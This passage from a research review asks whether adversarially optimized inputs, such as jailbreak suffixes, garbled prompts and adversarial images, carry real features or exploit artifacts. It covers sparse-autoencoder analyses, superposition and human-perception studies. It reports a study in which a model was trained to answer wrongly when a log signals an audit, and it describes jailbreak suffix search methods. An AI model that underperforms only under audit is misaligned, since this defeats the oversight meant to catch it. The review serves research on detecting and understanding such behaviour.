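Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison, because researchers can count and label the features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, were mainly interested in autoencoders as a defence, but they also compared which features different suffixes activate. They took the most active features for each suffix, between 59 and 135 of them depending on the model and search method, and computed the Jaccard index:

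$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two sets of features is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose one suffix activates features 2, 5, 9, 14 and 21, and another activates 5, 9, 14, 30 and 33. They share three features out of seven, so the index is 0.43. A random text that activates 9, 40, 41, 42 and 43 shares one feature out of nine with the first suffix, so the index is 0.11.

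On average, suffixes from different source models had an index of 0.36 with each other and 0.09 with random text. If the feature sets are equal in size, two suffixes share about half their features, while a suffix and a random text share about a sixth. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on "a shared sparse feature subspace".

But another comparison in the paper's appendix undercuts this. Random texts had an average index of 0.33 with each other, almost as high as the suffixes. In the example, a second random text might activate 40, 41, 42, 50 and 51, and its index with the first would be 0.43, the same as for the two suffixes. These are the results for GCG and for BEAST, a search method that builds suffixes from tokens the model itself considers likely:

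| Method and model | Two suffixes | Two random texts | Suffix and random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GCG, Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GCG, Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BEAST, Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| BEAST, Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BEAST, Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Llama is the only model in which suffixes clearly have more in common with each other than random texts do. In the other two models, suffixes differ from random texts but are about as similar to each other as random texts are. Any collection of similar texts, such as recipes, would probably give a result like this.

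Even a much higher overlap would not show what the shared features do. Some may respond to stray punctuation or mixed languages and have no effect on whether the model complies. The index also counts a barely active feature the same as a dominant one. To find out whether the shared features matter, researchers would have to remove them and see whether the suffixes stop working, then do the same with equally active features that the suffixes don't share. The comparison also leaves out readable jailbreaks, which the original test calls for. If the suffixes activated many of the same features as role-play prompts that get the same answers, this would be evidence of a common mechanism.

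### Searching for a feature instead of an output

The test can also be run in reverse, by choosing a feature and searching for a prompt that activates it, rather than finding a prompt by its output and then looking at its features. If unrelated tokens can strongly activate any feature, the resulting prompts should look arbitrary, but if a feature responds only to its usual content, the prompts should include that content even when the search ignores readability.

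In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran such searches on autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no recognizable pattern) to 5 (the feature's pattern is obvious). For plain GCG, prompts with stronger activation tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.645). Some prompts activated a feature more strongly than the best example from a large text collection did. Nearly all of these contained a recognizable pattern but were otherwise gibberish. Adding a penalty for unlikely text did not make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret.

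The relationship was less clear at lower activations, where Cardoso and colleagues expect more interference. Their result suggests that unrelated tokens may activate a feature weakly, but strong activation usually requires input containing the concept the feature represents. This would limit how much an optimized input can do through interference. The raters saw each feature's explanation and typical examples while scoring, which makes a pattern easier to find, and one rater was an author.

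The search objective also affects which prompts are found. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log in the prompt indicated an audit, then tried to recover this trigger. A search that only rewarded wrong answers never found text resembling it. When they trained a probe to detect the trigger and searched for prompts that moved activations along the probe's direction, the prompts came much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method would not uncover an unknown one. Still, the result suggests that prompts selected only for their output can lack content that a search along the right internal direction would find.

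#### Answer tokens and meaning

Saini and colleagues, who searched for prompts that move activations away from a sycophancy direction, also tried a version that builds this direction from the 20 autoencoder features that differ most between sycophantic and other examples. As a control, they searched for prompts that push along a random direction. These are the percentages of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer:

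| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Search along a random direction | 74.1 | 84.6 | 81.5 |
| Search on the output (GCG) | 55.8 | 73.5 | 58.7 |
| Search on the sycophancy direction | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| Search on autoencoder features | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 |

Moving activations a long way in random directions had almost no effect, so the direction matters. Targeting the internal direction worked better than targeting the output in Llama and Qwen, but targeting the output worked best in Gemma.

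Some of these prompts work by exploiting the answer labels. The questions offer two options, and the sycophantic one is often labeled "(A)". Several prompts, particularly from the version without the autoencoder, contain the other label, as in the fragment "apol al al b". The stray "b" makes the answer "B" more likely, whatever the question is about. Saini and colleagues attribute the effect to induction heads, which are attention heads that make a model repeat patterns from earlier in the text.

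Other prompts changed the output in a way that looks more like a change of attitude. Those from the autoencoder version made "Yes", "True" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. On a related task, in which models choose between immediate and later rewards, prompts from both versions made words like "Future" and "Wait" more likely. The researchers call this semantic steering.

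The overall scores can't show whether a prompt reduces sycophancy by priming a letter or by making the model more critical. A score of 50% is interpreted as neutral, but a model that always picked "(B)" would also score 50% if the sycophantic answer were "(A)" half of the time. Swapping the labels on the same questions would distinguish the two mechanisms, because a prompt that primes a letter would then push the model towards the sycophantic answer, while one that makes the model more critical would still reduce sycophancy.

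A prompt can also steer the meaning of a model's output without having a related meaning itself. One prompt that reduced sycophancy in Llama reads "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher". In another experiment, the search started from readable instructions. It changed "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" to "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", and the error rate fell from 69.16% to 56.25%. The new prompt no longer mentions disagreement, though the final "Yet" may help by suggesting an objection.

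Saini and colleagues also counted active autoencoder features and found about 50 per token without a prompt. Adding the sycophancy direction to the activations raised this above 150, while prompts from the autoencoder version kept it between 50 and 60. Unreadable text can therefore change a model's behavior without greatly increasing the number of active features. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder version, because its search already used autoencoder features.

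### Can we trust the labels on unusual inputs?

These comparisons depend on how accurately the features are labeled. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and describing what they have in common. Those texts come from ordinary sources, so the label is a guess about how the feature will behave on a string like "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

A feature's label can be wrong even on ordinary text. Graham and colleagues found a feature that responds mostly to the number "1" but had a misleading label. GPT-4o had the label and the examples that activated the feature most, yet it failed to write text that activated it strongly, while an optimized search succeeded. Another feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but the search activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Optimized inputs can therefore test a label on cases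 that the example texts never covered.

Abstract labels are particularly doubtful. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few tokens associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contains no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features. For the rest, they used a language model to help construct counterexamples, and no feature passed all the tests.

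Ma and colleagues attribute this to how autoencoders learn. Training penalizes every active feature, so a recurring word incurs little penalty because one feature covers it, while reasoning that takes a different form each time would need many. The same could happen with features labelled "harm" or "refusal". An optimized string might activate a "harm" feature because it contains a particular token, without the model representing anything about harm.

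Autoencoders can also exaggerate the difference between two prompts. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to an input can substantially alter which features are active while barely affecting the model's own activations. Some of these changes may occur at the cutoff in autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features near this cutoff can disappear when someone paraphrases a text, and that rare features are the most affected. Saiyed and colleagues also keep only the top features in their comparison, so some of the disagreement between suffixes could be noise from the cutoff.

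Information can also be present in a model's activations but missing from the features an autoencoder extracts from them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared the two on a set of photographs. A classifier trained on the original activations had an F1 score of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But training an autoencoder to reconstruct ordinary activations doesn't guarantee how its features will behave on other kinds of input.

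Cardoso and colleagues' results on gibberish indicate that when a feature is very active, its usual pattern is probably in the text. Weak activations are much less reliable evidence, and an attack that works by adding up many small overlaps would produce mostly weak ones. It therefore helps to check how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations on the optimized input. If the error is much larger than on ordinary text, the features leave out part of what the model is computing, and the missing part may be what makes the input work.

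## Are adversarial images bugs or features?

One can test whether optimized inputs carry real information by training a new network on them and seeing whether it learns anything true about ordinary inputs. This does not require labelling any features. The test is clearest with adversarial images, which are photographs with small, optimized changes. A changed photograph can still plainly show a dog, so if a network learns something about frogs from it, that information must have come from the change.

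Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this test on image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial changes to a photograph manipulate patterns that people can't see but that help to predict what it shows. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial images as a symptom of flaws in the networks.

### Robust and non-robust features

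Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers do, for any function that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and that a feature $f$ averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

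It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, is useful on ordinary images but fails the second condition.

An invented example shows how a signal can be reliable yet easy to reverse. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose each number is one level higher than average in dog photographs and one level lower in cat photographs, and also varies independently with a standard deviation of 30 levels. The difference would be too small to notice at any single point, but averaging all 3,072 numbers cancels out most of the variation. The average has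 a standard deviation of only about half a level, so it identifies the animal about 97% of the time. An attacker who lowers every number by two levels gives a typical dog photograph the average expected of a cat, and the picture still looks the same to a person.

Ordinary training reinforces any signal that helps a classifier predict the label, whether that signal is ears or a faint pattern of this kind. Adversarial training favors ears, because the classifier learns from images with the most damaging small changes already added.

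Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to filter the training data. For each photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in that classifier's second-to-last layer. A new classifier given only ordinary training on these images was fairly resistant to small perturbations. When the researchers built the images with a standard classifier instead, a classifier trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the patterns in the training data as well as on the network and the training method.

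### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment isolates the non-robust features. It has five steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a frog.
3. Change the photograph slightly, within a size limit $\varepsilon$, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class $t$:

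$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on these photographs alone, then test it on unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. These are the accuracies on the unchanged test photographs, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of the larger ImageNet collection with fewer classes:

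| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a classifier trained on labels assigned by the fixed rule should do even worse. Every photograph labeled "frog" visibly shows a dog, so a person who learned from this set would call every real dog a frog and get nothing right. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned what frogs look like from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited a peculiarity of the first classifier, the new one could not have learned anything about real frogs from them.

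Ilyas and colleagues repeated the training with five network designs. The designs that learned more from the changed photographs were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for the first classifier. The researchers conclude that perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data rely on similar non-robust features.

### The replies

The online journal Distill published a set of replies a few months later. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) noted that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. With random targets, the visible content of the original image is unrelated to the label, so even a slight trace of "frog" would help predict the label. To measure this effect, Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% with random targets but 6.81%, worse than guessing,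 with the fixed rule. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. The leak is more serious when compared with the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%. The fixed-rule result is more reliable because the visible content in that dataset consistently suggests the wrong answer.

Eric Wallace also objected, suggesting that the new classifier was in effect copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this description but argue that it is compatible with their own explanation. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs can pass on this association through its mistakes, but the association only helps on new photographs if photographs of frogs do tend to have green backgrounds.

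#### Perturbations that teach nothing

The most important reply was from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that fool one classifier without carrying usable information about the target class. The method trains ten further classifiers $f_i$ on the same task and looks for a change that makes the classifier $f$ choose the target $t$ while the others keep choosing the correct class $y$:

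$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, moving each label to the next class on the list. No color value changed by more than 8 levels out of 255. In the table, the "shifted label" is the wrong answer a model would give if it had learned from the visible content of the training photographs.

| | Standard search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
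| Fools the classifier it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New classifier gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New classifier gives the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transferred, and a classifier trained on them learned from the visible content instead. The added term may also strengthen whatever marks a photograph as a dog, which would make it harder to learn anything about frogs. So these perturbations may still contain some information about the target class, but if they do, other networks can't use it.

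Even with the standard search, Nakkiran's new classifier gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. When the attack limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value, the classifier gave the correct label slightly more often, at 33.2% versus 27.3%. How strongly a network favors non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise and 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. After it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), flipped its classification of almost every test image.

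Engstrom and colleagues replied that their argument allows for some adversarial examples being bugs, but that fixing bugs won't remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, because the perturbations that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool it.

#### What the experiment established

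Both sides agree that an ordinary search on an ordinary image classifier finds perturbations that carry real information about the target class, and that a search designed to avoid such information can still find perturbations that fool the classifier. We therefore can't tell from an attack's success or noisy appearance which kind of perturbation it used.

However, the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a pattern counts as "useful" here even if it is an accident of how someone assembled the collection. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes such accidents from small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features, and argues that the entangled patterns make non-robust features easier to interpret than they seem. Gorton and Lewis offer another reading of the experiment, in which the perturbations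 encode overlapping combinations of useful circuits.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature also covers more than the experiment demonstrates. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a robust feature mixed with a useless, fragile one meets the definition. Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous because, by this standard, every dataset has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues concede that it needs refining, but point out that such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-rule result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new classifier would learn nothing that helps on real photographs.

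### Do people see anything in these images?

If the perturbations carry information, people might be able to recognize some of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as always noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues instead that perturbations contain features people can recognize, and suggests that these features partly explain why networks can learn from seemingly wrong labels.

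#### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images, including some by Nguyen and colleagues, that earlier researchers had made to fool classifiers. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterned images and guessed which of two labels the classifier had given each one. The other label was drawn at random from those of the remaining images. People picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

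People might have done this by matching colors, for example choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran another version in which the alternative label was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel". They also offered all 48 labels at once and reported that 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance.

That last figure sounds better than it is. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, noted that chance is one match in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed. They then worked out the average agreement in each experiment:

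| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Agreement was above chance in every task, but a few images account for much of it. One of the patterned images, for example, looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance.

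Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments. For ten of the patterned images, they chose alternative labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the classifier's label. For example, the classifier had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The classifier had picked its label from a thousand options with over 99% confidence. People seem to get a rough idea of the category from such images, while the classifier seems to get much more information than people do.

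#### Subtle changes to real photographs

A labelling task may also underestimate what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone argue in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that much human perceptual knowledge is latent or can't be reported explicitly, so comparisons with machines can mismeasure the overlap. More sensitive tests measure small shifts in people's choices.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers optimized the perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the human eye does. The changes were visible, at 32 levels out of 255 in the main test, but generally didn't alter what a person with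 unlimited time would see.

Any visible noise makes a photograph harder to recognize, so the researchers needed controls. In one, they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its overall statistics but destroyed its effect on networks. In 61 of 91 comparisons, participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one (one person could contribute up to three comparisons). The other control used slightly larger changes of 40 levels and gave participants only wrong answers to choose from. For example, they might see an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class significantly more often than chance in all three groups of images, so the perturbations did more than obscure the picture.

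In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelet perturbed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. They had to pick the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Their preference changed with the question, which noise alone can't explain.

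People chose the version the networks would choose about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even changes of 2 levels had a detectable effect, with people choosing the predicted version 52% of the time. But a network not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. So people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks, but give them far less weight.

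People's sensitivity also depends on which network produced the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues found that participants preferred perturbations from a self-attention network to those from a convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the whole image. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations from standard networks hardly affected how people categorized photographs. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks changed about 90% of people's answers at the largest size mentioned, though even these perturbations were much smaller than the usual distance between two natural photographs. Training a network to ignore fragile patterns apparently leaves an attacker with patterns that people also use.

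Two newer studies support the same conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compared models with brain scans from regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found brain-like directions only in adversarially trained models. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that combines several image resolutions. Some changes of at most 8 levels made a house look like a road to both the classifier and a lecture audience. The audience test was informal and offered a limited choice of labels, but it casts doubt on the common assumption that changes of this size never alter what people see.

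#### Images that a network treats as the same

These experiments all test whether people respond to patterns that affect networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks need the patterns that people rely on. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They call the result a model metamer. It resembles an evil twin, the garbled prompt that has the same effect as a readable one, but the search for a metamer matches internal activations instead of outputs.

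About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, but people recognized fewer from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages. The same happened with all ten standard networks tested, and results were similar for sounds from two speech-recognition networks. By the late stages, the networks had discarded most of what a person needs to recognize the object.

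When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks also had trouble recognizing them. If the networks had all discarded the same details, they should have recognized one another's metamers easily. Each network therefore seems to discard different details, which fits the artifact view better than the idea that networks share a visual code people can't read.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, though never as easy as real photographs. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's label the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes protects against them. The metamer results suggest that any such protection is limited. *Quantifying task-relevant representational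 similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that adversarially trained networks also still make different errors from people.

### From pixels to tokens

Text has no equivalent of a change too small to see. A color value can change by two levels out of 255, but a token can only stay the same or be replaced. The definition of a robust feature still applies to text, because $\Delta$ can be any set of allowed changes, such as adding up to 20 tokens. But keeping pixel changes small nearly guarantees that the correct label stays the same, while limiting the number of tokens doesn't. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a model that changes its answer in response hasn't made a mistake.

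An image attack can also add up thousands of tiny effects, as in the example with dogs and cats, whereas a ten-token string can be changed in only ten places, and the vocabulary limits the options at each. Small effects could still add up inside the network, because each token's embedding has thousands of dimensions. The continuous prompts that Kervadec and colleagues tested are closer to the image case, since their vectors don't have to match any token. These prompts also produced more correct factual answers than prompts made of real tokens, as one would expect if the vocabulary restricts the search.

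One could adapt the relabelling experiment to text by taking film reviews, searching for a few tokens that reverse a sentiment classifier's prediction on each one, adding them and switching the label. A new classifier would then be trained on these reviews and tested on unaltered ones. The original words would always be paired with the wrong label in training, so accuracy above 50% would mean that the new classifier had learned about sentiment from the added tokens. The search would have to exclude openly positive or negative words. It would also have to find different tokens for each review, because the new classifier could simply learn to recognize a single trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

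Duan and colleagues ran a weaker test when they trained on garbled instructions. Their strings keep many of the original words and are paired with correct answers, so nothing in the data trains the model to give wrong ones.

Experiments like those on people could also test how well humans understand garbled text. Rakotonirina and colleagues labelled the important tokens while looking at the model's continuation, which made the task easier. Researchers could instead show people a string and ask which of several continuations the model produced. As with the volcano and the table lamp, the result would depend on the alternatives. If the string contained the word "critics", people could pick out a film review from a set of recipes, but that word wouldn't help them tell which of four film reviews the model wrote.

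## Does packing many features into few dimensions create these inputs?

In the example with dogs and cats, an attacker reversed a classifier's answer by making thousands of changes to an image, each too small to matter alone. Small effects could add up in the same way among the features inside a network. If the features' directions overlap, slightly activating many of them can activate another one that isn't in the input. Optimized inputs would then be a side effect of superposition, which lets networks store more features than they have dimensions.

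### How overlapping directions interfere

A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. Llama 3 8B distinguishes 128,256 output tokens using vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for these tokens can't all be at right angles. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

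If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and each direction $v_i$ has length 1, a later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ lies along $v_j$:

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The term $a_j$ is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference. If all directions were at right angles, every product $v_j^{\top} v_i$ in the sum would be zero, so there would be no interference. When directions overlap, the interference usually stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. The network can remove small amounts of it by subtracting a threshold and then applying ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

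An attacker can push the reading past the threshold by combining many small changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the target feature is absent, so $a_j = 0$. Forty other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the reading, but together they add 0.2, and the network detects a feature that isn't there. If the forty changes had random signs, most would cancel out and leave about √40 × 0.005 ≈ 0.03, which is below the threshold, so random noise of the same size usually does no harm.

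The attacker could also raise the target feature itself by 0.2. This would be a smaller change overall, because forty changes of 0.05 have a combined length of √40 × 0.05 ≈ 0.32. But the input would then contain some of the target feature, so detecting it would be correct, whereas interference produces a false reading.

### Toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list $x$ of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector and then tries to restore it:

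$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so $W^{\top}W$ contains all their overlaps. The row for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$ without superposition and more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$ with it. An attacker can tell from the small entries which other features to raise and which to lower.

The amount of superposition depends on how sparse the features are. A network with five features and two dimensions stores only the two most important features if its inputs are dense. When 80% of the input values are zero, it stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

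Elhage and colleagues then attacked networks of this kind, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data may not help, because superposition can remain the best solution for sparse inputs. But the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

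Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the average share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%. They measured superposition as features per dimension:

$$\frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

The numerator is the sum of all squared entries of $W$, and $m$ is the number of dimensions. The numerator roughly counts the stored features, because stored features have directions of length about 1 and dropped features have directions of length about 0. Sparser inputs led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

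Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make sparser networks look more robust, because more of their ReLU outputs are zero and block small changes. In a second experiment, they kept the sparsity the same and trained new networks on a mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

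Gorton and Lewis conclude that robustness and superposition control each other. However, they intervened on training, which changed both. The robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something else must have changed too.

Vulnerability also dropped sharply at the point where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are less vulnerable than others, and the formula for interference may explain why antipodal pairs would be one of them. Each feature in a pair overlaps only with its partner, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps. That one overlap is negative, so raising one feature when its partner is absent pushes the partner's reading below zero, and ReLU sets it back to zero.

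Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because networks drop the features that are easiest to attack. In a network of the same size, Elimadi made 30 features strong (values up to 6) and 70 faint (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity tested, even where ordinary training dropped none.

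Elimadi identifies the faint features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design makes this result almost inevitable. The attacks could be up to a tenth of the average input's length, which depends mostly on the strong features. At the highest sparsity, that limit is roughly 0.9, several times the largest value a faint feature can have, so storing faint features is of little use under attack. Non-robust features in real photographs may not be faint in this sense.

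### Which attacks work, and when they transfer

Stevinson and colleagues gave small networks a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and check that only the network's answer had changed. The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The most efficient way to raise class $k$ relative to class $j$ is a change

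$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In the trained networks, evidence for a class enters along roughly the same direction that the network uses to score that class. So the attack changes the evidence for every class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes that seem unrelated to the attack.

Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 follows the difference, (−1, 1). If class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the difference is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, so the attack strongly reduces that evidence. Both cases have the same number of features per dimension, but the different arrangements call for different attacks.

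Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost the direction given by the formula, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited evidence for superposition, because the best attack on any linear classifier follows the difference between two class directions, whether or not they overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

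The control experiments are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% with two classes but only 11.1% with eight. The number of classes can't fully explain the drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions still scored 87.2%.

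Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that this might happen if correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features in the same way. The networks don't need to use identical vectors, because rotating all the directions in a network together changes neither their overlaps nor the best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes' evidence tended to appear in the same input. When the evidence was uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

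### Larger image networks

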